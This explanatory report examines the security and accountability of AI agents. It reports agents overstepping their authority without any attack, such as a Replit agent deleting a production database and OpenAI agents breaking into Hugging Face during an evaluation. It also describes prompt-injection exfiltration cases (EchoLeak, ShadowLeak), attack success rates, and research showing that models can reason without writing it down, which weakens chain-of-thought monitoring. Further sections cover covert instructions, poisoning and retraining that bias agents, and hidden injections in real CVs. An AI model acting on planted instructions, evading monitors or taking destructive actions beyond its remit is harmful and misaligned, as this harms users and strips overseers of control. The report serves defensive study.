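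Copilot had very little autonomy in this case. It could not send email by itself, so the researchers needed the image and the Teams service. An agent with permission to send email could have sent the files directly.

In a related attack, ShadowLeak, researchers exploited a more autonomous system, ChatGPT's web-browsing Deep Research agent, when a user had connected it to a Gmail account. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive information in the inbox, add it to a web address and visit that address. Because the agent browsed from OpenAI's servers, the theft might not have appeared in the records of the user's browser or the employer's security software. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no evidence of a campaign against real users here either.

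### How design choices lead to breaches

EchoLeak depended on several design decisions, each of which made Copilot more useful. In a review of 128 papers on agent security published between 2023 and October 2025, Kim and colleagues describe seven such decisions, each on a scale from rigid to flexible.

Three of the seven factors affect how many ways an attacker has into the system: how much outside data the agent reads, whether it keeps a memory, and which tools it can use. A fourth, the workflow, affects how easily someone can divert the model. If developers fix the order of the steps, a planted instruction has few chances to change it, but if the model chooses each step as it goes, one instruction can redirect the whole task. The remaining three affect how much damage follows. They are the sensitivity of the data the agent can reach, the actions it can take, and the richness of its interface,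 since one that loads images automatically can leak data by doing so.

According to Kim and colleagues, risks build on one another in a cascade that begins when untrusted material enters the system. The model may follow instructions in that material, carry data from a private source to a public output, or act on something it has made up. Any of these can lead to leaked data, unauthorised changes or a large computing bill. In EchoLeak, the untrusted material was the email, and the private data leaked through a web address.

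Some cascades start with a mistake by the model. Programming agents sometimes try to install software packages that do not exist, because the model has invented a plausible name. Attackers have learned which names models often invent, and they publish malicious packages under those names. The agent then installs the attacker's code without having read any planted instructions.

The cascade organises published attacks, but Kim and colleagues do not measure how much each decision adds to the risk. Those effects would be hard to separate because the decisions can depend on one another in practice. Still, the cascade suggests that a developer who cannot stop the model from being fooled can limit the harm. If the payment software accepts only bank accounts that a person has already approved, the hidden line in the invoice cannot cause a payment to a new account.

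### Breaches with and without an attacker

Some breaches result from ordinary bugs in the servers, databases and web pages around an agent. Kim and colleagues cite cases in which servers exposed users' chats and credentials. In such cases the model may have worked correctly, and a conventional software repair will fix the bug.

An attack can also combine prompt injection with a software flaw. Researchers at Positive Security got Auto-GPT, an early agent, to visit a web page that told it to download and run a script. The agent ran the script in an isolated environment, but a faulty configuration let the script escape to the host computer. An attacker may not need such a flaw if the agent's tools are powerful enough. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) points out that whoever controls the agent's decisions can use its tools to run code or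 change settings, even if every tool works as designed.

An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. For example, a Replit programming agent deleted a production database, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. Filtering for hostile text does not help in such cases because there is none to find. Tighter permissions can help whether the cause is an attacker or the agent itself, provided the agent cannot get around them.

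Asking a person to approve each action could also help in both cases, but Nguyen and colleagues describe how this can fail. A user may see a request to approve "Update customer record" when the agent is about to modify a production database directly. Five agents working on one task may produce five requests, and people who receive too many start to approve them without reading. The researchers used generative AI to draft the threat list that includes these scenarios, and they did not test how often reviewers make such mistakes.

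### What OWASP's list covers

The best-known catalogue of these problems is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications (OWASP, 2025). OWASP, a community of software security specialists, released it in December 2025 with contributions from more than 100 researchers, companies and other organisations. The table lists the ten entries with examples, most of them from Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project.

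| Entry | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's goal | EchoLeak |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully | A request to "clean old items" deletes valid records |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acquires authority it should not have | The leaked GitHub token |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside component changes what the agent does | A tool returns text that the agent treats as its next task |
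| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Auto-GPT runs a script from a web page |
| Memory and context poisoning | False information affects later tasks | The attack on Gemini's memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges or alters messages between agents | A fake agent with a copied description |
| Cascading failures | One error spreads through connected agents | A false alarm leads security agents to shut down a network |
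| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment that the agent called safe |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its intended purpose | The Replit deletion |

The list includes failures that can happen without an attack, such as a cascading failure that starts with an honest mistake or an agent that goes rogue on its own. The list has no entry for unfair treatment of groups, and it mentions misleading explanations mainly as a way to get someone's approval.

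Announcing the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote that the ten entries "are not theoretical risks" but the experience of early adopters. Their evidence for this is mixed, because they name no incident for four of the entries, and EchoLeak, which they cite, was a demonstration by researchers. They also give no figures for how common each problem is, so a company can't assume the list is ranked by frequency.

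Nguyen and colleagues compared 16 security frameworks against their own list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's wider work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. That figure is probably an average score rather than the share of threats covered, because Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of the threats in any category.

### How often injection succeeds now

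Newer models resist prompt injection much better than older ones, but how often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting and on how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in an internal test, so successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker whose approach OpenAI also used to train the model, so an attacker with unfamiliar methods might do better.

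Direct attacks succeed even less often. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts to override higher-priority instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a similar difference for the previous generation, GPT-5.6, with attacks through tools and outside content succeeding more often than attacks typed into the chat. An agent therefore relies more on the weaker of these two defences as it reads more material on its own.

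In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, the success of attacks depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in a restricted programming environment, even after 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

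If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would have passed 78.6% after only eight attempts. The slower rise suggests that some test scenarios were easy to attack while others resisted nearly every attempt. A company therefore has to test its own system to learn its risk, since an average over many scenarios may describe none of them well.

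Later Claude models resisted attacks better in programming tasks. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that summarised Anthropic's system card, reports that attackers who adapted their methods succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, released in June, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5's sister model, Mythos 5, had the best result up to then on an injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*), so the June figures no longer describe its newest models. The figures also can't be used to rank OpenAI against Anthropic, because the companies used different attacks and tasks.

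Even a very low success rate can matter if attackers can keep trying. At 0.21% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would give about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that real attempts are not independent, so the true chance could be considerably lower. But anyone who can email an agent once can usually email it 200 times, and an agent that pays suppliers overnight could send the money before anyone noticed the repeated attempts.

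## Why is it harder to know what an agent did and why?

If an agent rejects the wrong applicant or pays the wrong account, someone has to work out how it happened. This is harder than with a chatbot because an agent takes many more steps, often while nobody is watching. The information needed to explain the error may be missing from any of four layers: the model's internal computation, its stated reasoning, the trace of what it did, and what the supplier discloses about design and testing. A good record in one layer does not make up for a gap in another. For example, a complete log of the hiring workflow would not show whether the supplier had ever tested the agent for age bias.

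### Four layers of opacity

At the deepest layer, a language model produces text through billions of arithmetic operations, and researchers can so far interpret only a small part of them. Nobody can tell from those operations whether a gap in employment lowered application 214's score. A chatbot's answer is just as hard to explain, but an agent makes many small choices that each need explaining. The employer usually can't examine the model at all, because it rents the model from a supplier.

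An agent's stated reasoning is easier to read, but it may not match what drove the decision. An agent that scores job applicants might write that one lacks management experience when an unfamiliar job title actually drove the score. This mismatch matters more when agents act autonomously, because people rely on the written reasoning to learn what an agent is about to do. An agent that works overnight also writes more reasoning than a recruiter could check in the morning, by a wide margin.

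The trace may not even establish what happened. The employer's log may record that the scorer opened the applicant database but not what the database returned, or it may contain the summary of application 214 but not the CV it was based on. As an agent uses more tools and delegates to other agents, the record spreads over more systems, some of which may keep no log.

Supplier disclosure covers what happened before the employer started using the agent. The employer may know that the supplier tested the underlying model, but not whether anyone tested the hiring agent built on it. The model's test results are less informative about a more autonomous agent, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions.

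### The employer and the applicant

Different things are hidden from the employer and the applicant, and each may have information the other needs. The employer can see that the summary of application 214 doesn't mention a nursing licence, but has no reason to suspect that anything was left out. The applicant knows she has a licence and would spot the mistake immediately, but she never sees the summary.

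She may not even know that an agent assessed her. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For 21 of them, it found no evidence that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Suppliers of business platforms generally leave that disclosure to their customers.

The employer and the applicant also need different explanations. An engineer can use a list of tool calls, while the applicant needs a reason she can check and contest. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed these problems. It points out that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Logs and explanations can help, but only if they are accurate, suit their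 audience and reach someone with the authority to act, such as a recruiter who can reverse a rejection.

### Written reasoning as evidence

When a model works through a problem in ordinary language, overseers can read this written reasoning, called its chain of thought, and may spot misbehaviour before it happens. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last.

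In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model with that control could leave out whatever a monitor was looking for. The evidence has since become less encouraging. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* reported that some kinds of training can increase this control. It also found that models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning without writing it down.

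The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reached a similar view after testing new models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than the institute anticipated.

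OpenAI's findings concern what models can do, and a model that can reason without writing anything down may not do so in a given case. OpenAI also calls its two measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model. Still, an employer cannot tell from the scorer's explanation alone whether that explanation is complete.

Many employers would not see a model's original reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviews suppliers' documentation, OpenAI gives customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. An auditor may therefore be reading a summary of an inaccurate explanation.

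### When the trace is complete

Even if the employer keeps a trace of every step, a workflow that takes 20 steps per application will produce a log of 40,000 steps for 2,000 applicants. Reading only the last few steps before a rejection would not be enough, because the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out.

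Summaries make such mistakes harder to find. If the summariser leaves out the nursing licence, the scorer's step will look correct. A reviewer would have to compare the summary with the original CV to notice the omission.

The scorer may also give the same application three points today and five tomorrow, because language models often answer identical input differently. The trace records only one run, so a reader can't tell from it whether three points was typical, or whether the score would have been higher without the gap in employment.

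Finally, the employer's complete trace may stop where another company's system begins. Jenkins and colleagues note that one workflow can combine a model, search system and tools from different firms, any of which may own the log an investigator needs. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, a platform from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and those customers cannot inspect the OpenAI model it runs on.

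### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers use a task called failure attribution to measure how well a trace explains a failure. Given the log of a failed run, a person or model must name the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the automated version, using 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

An agent's error at a given step is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to follow from the correction, would have turned failure into success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts spent 84 hours between them labelling failures this way, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

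The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o read each log all at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly narrow it to the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step worked best for naming the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, slightly above the 11.6% expected from random guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step.

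Newer models are much better at tracing the same failures. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 and other recent models in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They also had a model turn each log into a graph showing which steps reused earlier output, then work backwards through the graph from the failure. The table compares accuracy when the model does not know the correct answer to the original task, which an employer usually would not know either.

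| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Longer logs: agent | Longer logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best GPT-4o result in each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 reading the whole log | 67.2% | 46.4% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Opus 5 with the graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

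On the short logs, most of the improvement came from the newer model. Organising the log mattered more for the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose step accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4% when the researchers only grouped consecutive steps by the same agent. Bakish and colleagues also report that Opus 5 came within three steps of the right one in 84% of the short logs, but three steps is a wide margin in logs of at most ten. On the longer logs, even the graph method missed the exact step in about seven cases out of ten.

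Some of these failures may be impossible to explain from the logs, which contain what the agents wrote but not what they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, for this reason, at least 21% of the 184 cases can't be reliably attributed. They collected 220 new failures with inputs, outputs and system settings. A model that could search these full traces and knew the correct answer to the task named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and settings, accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step.

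Which agent is at fault also depends on how researchers assign blame. Suppose the summariser omits the nursing licence, and a checking agent that should compare the summary with the CV misses the omission. The summariser caused the failure by Zhang and colleagues' definition, because its error came first. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the workflow could still have recovered until then.

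Experts who read the same complete log disagreed about which steps caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases, as In, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. The researchers argue that models score badly at identifying these steps largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. When they sampled several answers from recent models, the answers matched the experts' differing views well. Having several plausible answers helps an engineer find things to fix, but is less helpful for deciding who is responsible, because each firm in the workflow could point to a plausible mistake in another firm's part.

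Zhang and colleagues also found their methods more useful for identifying which agent fails most often over many runs than for explaining a single run. An employer could use that pattern to improve the workflow, but it would not explain why applicant 214 was turned down.

### Testing a cause by running the workflow again

A model that reads a finished log has to guess what would have happened if something in the run had been different. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading the log this way cannot distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They argue that an investigator should instead restore the system to a point midway through the run, change one thing in the history the agent sees, and let the run continue.

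Researchers can also create failures with a known cause. The benchmark Who&When Pro, described in *ReCast* (2026), contains 12,326 runs that succeeded and then failed after its designers inserted a single error. Real failures, however, may have more than one cause.

Restoring a run exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a test environment at 24 points and resumed from each copy, using a fixed script in place of a model. The resumed run differed from the original in nine of the 24 cases when the simulated tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The saved copies left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. The final grade never changed, so an investigator who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem. Exact replay may be impossible when the model runs on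 a supplier's servers.

Giloni, Picardi and colleagues (2025), in *CAIR*, use reruns to rank agents by their influence on a workflow's final output. For the hiring workflow, the method would work as follows:

1. The employer chooses a typical request for each kind of task, runs the workflow, and records which agents act and what each receives and produces.
2. For one agent, such as the scorer, a language model writes a replacement output that differs as much as possible from the original but is still a valid response to the same input.
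3. The workflow continues from the replacement and produces a new final output.
4. The software converts the texts into vectors and calculates 1 minus their cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two texts are. This gives the change in the final output (FOC) and in the agent's own output (AOC).
5. It adjusts for the size of the replacement: OC = FOC − AF × AOC. The factor AF is the share of the agents in the run that had yet to finish, counting the one whose output changed.
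6. It counts how many agents joined, dropped out or changed places (WC), and calculates the agent's influence as α × OC + β × WC. The user sets the weights α and β.
7. It repeats this for every agent and ranks them.

Suppose four agents act in turn and the scorer acts second, so its AF is 0.75. If a change of 0.4 in its output changes the final output by 0.5, its OC is 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.2. The summariser acts first, so its AF is 1. If its output must change by 0.6 to have the same effect, its OC is 0.5 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.1. The scorer therefore ranks higher if the order of the agents stays the same.

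For a new application, the software looks up the most similar typical request and reuses its ranking of agents, so it predicts which agents will matter without examining what happened to that applicant. An influential agent may also be right, as when a scorer rejects a nurse who has no licence.

Giloni and colleagues tested the method on 30 workflows. They had no true ranking of the agents' influence, so they compared the method's rankings with those from an established technique for finding which inputs matter most to a statistical model. The two methods agreed on the most influential agent 76% of the time overall, but only 35% in plain chains like the hiring workflow. In those chains, a simpler measure based only on how the agents are connected agreed with the established technique 48% of the time.

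### What suppliers disclose

People who cannot rerun an agent depend on what its supplier publishes. The first survey, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems available in 2024. Of these, 19.4% had a published safety policy and fewer than 10% had published results of external safety tests. The 2025 edition covers fewer systems in more detail and uses different criteria, so the two editions cannot be used to measure a trend.

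For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The suppliers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Only four agents had a system card (a document about testing and risks) that covered the agent itself and not just its model. Business platforms, the category a hiring agent would probably fall into, lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

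The index also covers what users can see while an agent works. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit.

These counts cover information that was public by the end of 2025. A supplier may test an agent without publishing the results, or show customers more under contract. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside company test Breeze for security holes but published neither the method nor the results. An employer would know that Breeze was tested, but not what the testers tried or whether they got in.

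## Can tampering with an agent make its decisions biased?

An intruder who gets into an agent such as Breeze could make it favour one group of people over another by changing what it reads. Researchers have done this in experiments, and the effect ranged from almost nothing to very large, depending mainly on the model and on how much of the system the researchers controlled. Job applicants also tamper with real hiring systems by hiding text in their CVs, but nobody has shown that this makes hiring less fair to any group.

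### Where someone can tamper

The simplest way to tamper with the hiring workflow is to edit the scorer's standing instructions. This requires the kind of access that somebody misused in 2025 to alter the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok. A person without that access might still plant a document where the agent searches, a note in its memory, or a misleading tool description. The evidence that tampering produces bias between groups of people is much stronger for edited instructions than for the other three methods.

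Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification in RAG*, added credible-looking but slanted texts to the collections that four models searched before answering multiple-choice questions about social groups. The share of stereotyped answers rose in every comparison. On questions about age, it rose from 20% to 90% with Llama-3-8B and from 20% to 70% with GPT-4o-mini. The models were answering quiz questions rather than making decisions about people, and the round percentages suggest that some tests had only about 20 questions. An attacker could also tamper with the search component itself. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) describes an attack during training that links certain queries to biased material about a chosen group.

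Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) found in *MemoryDojo* that all five memory systems they tested could store a malicious instruction and let it influence later sessions. Their benchmark concerns agents' behaviour in general. Prejudiced remarks from a user can widen gaps between groups once an agent remembers them, so an attacker could probably plant such remarks to widen those gaps on purpose, but no published experiment seems to have tried this.

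Tool descriptions raise a different fairness problem. *ToolTweak* (2025) and *BiasBusters* (2025) both report that rewriting a tool's description makes agents choose that tool more often, which is unfair to competing suppliers. It would be unfair to applicants only if it led an agent to use a worse tool on them, for example if a hiring agent picked a badly designed aptitude test because its description was persuasive. Evidence of this is missing.

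### Why accuracy can look normal

Suppose a school uses an agent to predict which students will fail, and tampering changes its predictions for ten women from fail to pass. If five of those women pass and five fail, the agent is right about five of the ten both before and after the tampering. Its accuracy is unchanged, although it now predicts better results for women and the same results for men.

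Attacks on older statistical models already aimed to bias their decisions. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) described how to plant records in training data to make a model unfair, ideally without losing much accuracy. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) describes a method with the same goal that works on more kinds of model.

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, however, accuracy mostly fell, in one case from 80% to 10%. They counted an answer as accurate only if it was unbiased, so more stereotyped answers almost inevitably lowered accuracy. A school or employer that checks decisions against later results can't rely on a drop in accuracy to reveal bias.

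### Hidden instructions to favour one sex

Wu and colleagues tested altered instructions on two public datasets, one of 395 mathematics students and one of 649 students of Portuguese. The task was to predict who would fail. They built three pipelines:

1. A single agent makes the prediction.
2. An explanation agent first summarises patterns in the data, and the prediction agent uses that summary.
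3. A conventional statistical predictor and a judge agent join the other two. If the predictor and the prediction agent agree on pass or fail, the system uses the predictor's figure. If they disagree, the judge decides.

The researchers then gave one or more of the agents a covert instruction to favour either women or men in borderline cases. They ran every condition three times on each of five models and compared the results with those from the same pipeline without the instruction.

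Their measure, Favor Bias Strength (FBS), is

FBS = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₂ − b₂),

where b is a group's predicted failure rate before tampering, r is the rate afterwards, group 1 is the favoured group and group 2 is the other. Suppose an agent predicts that 30% of women and 30% of men will fail. After someone tells it to favour women, it predicts 20% and 35%. FBS is then (0.30 − 0.20) + (0.35 − 0.30) = 0.15, which means that the gap between the groups moved 15 percentage points in women's favour. A negative score means it moved the other way.

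FBS measures how much an agent's decisions shift, not whether they are fair. If the untampered agent had been too harsh on women, an instruction favouring them could narrow the gap between the groups and still produce a positive score.

The table shows the results for mathematics when the instruction favoured women. "Sum" adds the effects of tampering with only the explanation agent, only the prediction agent and only the judge.

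| Model | Two agents: prediction agent only | Two agents: both | With predictor and judge: prediction agent only | With predictor and judge: sum | With predictor and judge: all three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.476 | 0.497 | 0.077 | 0.188 | 0.366 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 0.183 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.194 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.165 | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.125 | 0.161 | 0.065 | 0.128 | 0.083 |
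| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.076 | 0.111 | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.090 |
| Average | 0.205 | 0.225 | 0.054 | 0.153 | 0.157 |

Gemini 3 was by far the easiest to influence. When both agents were exposed, the gap between women and men moved by about 50 percentage points (a score of 0.497). Wu and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's scores as near zero in almost all conditions, though one reached 0.165.

Adding the predictor and the judge reduced the average effect of tampering with the prediction agent by 74%, from 0.205 to 0.054. Much of that improvement came from Gemini 3. Without it, the average reduction was 65%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was only 30%. The protection also weakened when the researchers tampered with every agent: the average effect was then 0.157, about 30% lower than in the fully exposed two-agent pipeline.

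The effect also depended on which gender the instruction favoured. With a single agent, favouring women had an average effect of 0.246 in the mathematics dataset, compared with 0.095 for favouring men. In the Portuguese dataset, favouring men had the larger effect, 0.159 compared with 0.059. Wu and colleagues suggest that an instruction is more effective when the favoured group already passes more often in the data, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

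### Is the combined effect larger than the sum?

Tampering with several agents produced more bias than the separate effects added together in only two of the five models in Wu and colleagues' table. For Gemini 3 in the largest pipeline, the combined effect was 0.366, while the separate effects added up to 0.188. For GPT-5.4, the combined effect was 0.103 and the sum was 0.070. The combined effect was smaller than the sum for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek 3.2 and Qwen 3.6+, and averaged over all five models the two were almost identical. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the combined effect is larger, giving Gemini 3 as their example and saying that other models show similar patterns.

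The GPT-5.4 result could easily be due to chance. The researchers kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, which is about 79 students in the mathematics dataset. If the sexes were roughly equal in number, changing one student's prediction would move FBS by about 0.025, so GPT-5.4's excess of 0.033 is equivalent to little more than one changed prediction.

For Gemini 3, the excess is too large to dismiss in this way, but the pipeline's design may explain it. A biased prediction agent disagrees with the statistical predictor more often, which sends more cases to the judge, and a judge that hasn't been tampered with can correct them. A biased judge has little influence when disagreements are rare, which may be why tampering with Gemini 3's judge alone had an effect of only 0.008. Tampering with both agents creates more disagreements and biases how the judge settles them. An employer who relies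 on a second agent to check the first is therefore better protected if no one person can alter both.

### Instructions that do not ask for discrimination

Anyone who read Wu and colleagues' instruction would see its purpose. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for instructions that were harder to recognise. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B approve or deny 1,500 pairs of fictional mortgage applications, identical except that one applicant had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. The model approved 27.3% of the applicants with names common among White Americans and 27.1% of the others, so it would have passed an ordinary fairness test.

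A second model then repeatedly rewrote the instructions, keeping versions that lowered approvals for Black-sounding names while trying not to change approvals for the other names. None of the resulting instructions openly asked for racial discrimination, which the mortgage model refuses when asked directly. On 500 new pairs, the strongest of four attempts produced approval rates of 37.6% for White-sounding names and 10.0% for Black-sounding ones. The weakest produced rates of 19.6% and 17.8%.

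In the best attempt, the overall approval rate fell slightly, from 27.2% to 23.8%, so a lender watching only that rate might have noticed nothing unusual. The other three attempts lowered it to between 12% and 19%, which would be easier to spot.

Tripathy and Buckmann also created a strong bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's 12 billion internal values, for less than a dollar. Someone could do this to a freely downloadable model before an employer installed it. A fairness test therefore applies only to the exact model and instructions the auditor examined.

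### One corrupted agent among several

Sometimes an attacker controls just one agent's output. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) simulated this with groups of five agents that predicted a person's income, or whether the person would reoffend or be readmitted to hospital. The researchers replaced selected answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, each with an openly sexist reason, and tracked what the other agents did.

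The effect of tampering depended heavily on how the agents were connected. The researchers measured the gap between how often the system said yes to men and to women for whom yes was the right answer. In a chain like the hiring workflow, one corrupted answer widened this gap by up to 0.70, out of a maximum of 1. When all five agents read one another's answers and then voted, the largest increase was 0.25, with four agents corrupted. When a central agent consulted four others, corrupting the central agent had a much larger effect than corrupting up to three of the others.

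Those largest figures come from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and other models behaved differently. In chains, Gemma 4 26B tended to move away from the planted bias, so an attacker trying to help men might have helped women. With Gemma 4 12B, one corrupted answer changed up to 20% of final decisions in a chain but barely changed the gap between the sexes, because the changes cancelled out. An auditor comparing only group averages would have missed those changed decisions.

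Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, also found that the effect depended on the model when they instructed some agents to favour or disfavour a group. Systems built on Llama-3.1-8B gave noticeably more stereotyped answers when only two of 16 agents were instructed this way, while GPT-4o-mini stayed fairly stable. Warning the other agents about suspicious messages helped in most cases, but did little for Llama. Denser communication increased bias when there was no attack, whereas Chataigner and colleagues found that it weakened an attack. These results are compatible because hearing from more agents helps if most of them are unbiased, but can do harm if they share a stereotype.

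### Hidden text in real CVs

The researchers in these experiments chose which group to favour, whereas a job applicant usually wants to favour only themselves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, measured how often applicants try prompt injection, using 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One dataset held 83,277 CVs from July 2024 to November 2025. The other held 113,405, collected from several employers' systems between July 2019 and December 2025.

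Their detector first looked for text a person could not see, such as white letters on a white page or one-point type. A language model then judged whether the hidden text was a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The detector flagged 1.19% of CVs in the first dataset and 0.91% in the second, 2,030 in all.

Zhang and colleagues call these figures a lower bound, but this is uncertain. They estimate that about 14% of the flags were wrong, which would make the true rates lower. The detector may also have missed some hidden text, which would make the rates higher. They found none in 100 CVs that had passed both this detector and a second one, but a sample of that size cannot rule out hidden text in 2% or 3% of such CVs, and even 1% would roughly double the total.

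In the longer dataset, the share of CVs with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the shorter one, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. The estimated number of such CVs kept rising because hireEZ's customers received more applications. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rate to rise and fear of detection caused it to fall, but they did not test either explanation.

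Only about 140 of the 196,682 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained a hidden instruction. Over 90% of the flagged CVs (90.5% in the shorter dataset and 95.7% in the longer one) contained none. Applicants mostly hid extra professional content instead, especially lists of skills, and some copied the requirements from the job advertisement. This trick predates language models and also works on software that counts keywords.

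The detector flagged some groups of applicants slightly more often than others. In the shorter dataset, it flagged 1.29% of applicants in Asia, 1.23% in Europe and 1.01% in North America. People with master's degrees had slightly higher rates than those with bachelor's degrees in both datasets, and people with doctorates had the lowest, though that figure is based on only 12 cases. Rates were above average for entry-level and executive applicants and below average for managers. HireEZ had removed personal details from the CVs, and the study has no figures by sex or race.

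### Who gains and who loses a place

Zhang and colleagues had no record of hiring decisions, so they could not tell whether hidden text helped anyone. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested this with invented applicants. Two models ranked ten CVs for an IT support job before and after the researchers added a line to one or more of them. The line either praised the candidate or told the model to rank that candidate above the others, without adding any qualifications.

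When all ten candidates were equally experienced and only one CV had the added line, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up by about four places, whether the line was praise or an instruction. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, moved the candidate up 0.6 places for praise and 2.4 for an instruction. The advantage shrank as more candidates added the line, and with DeepSeek it nearly disappeared once eight of the ten had it. Cheating therefore helps a candidate most when most applicants are honest, and it harms those applicants, because a candidate who rises four places pushes four others down. Baxi and colleagues did not measure how the honest candidates fared as cheating spread.

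In another test, five candidates had ten years' experience and the other five had half that. When one of the less experienced candidates added an instruction, DeepSeek ranked that person 6.5 places higher on average. Only four others were equally inexperienced, so the candidate must have passed at least 2.5 more experienced people on average. Baxi and colleagues understate this result when they say that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones.

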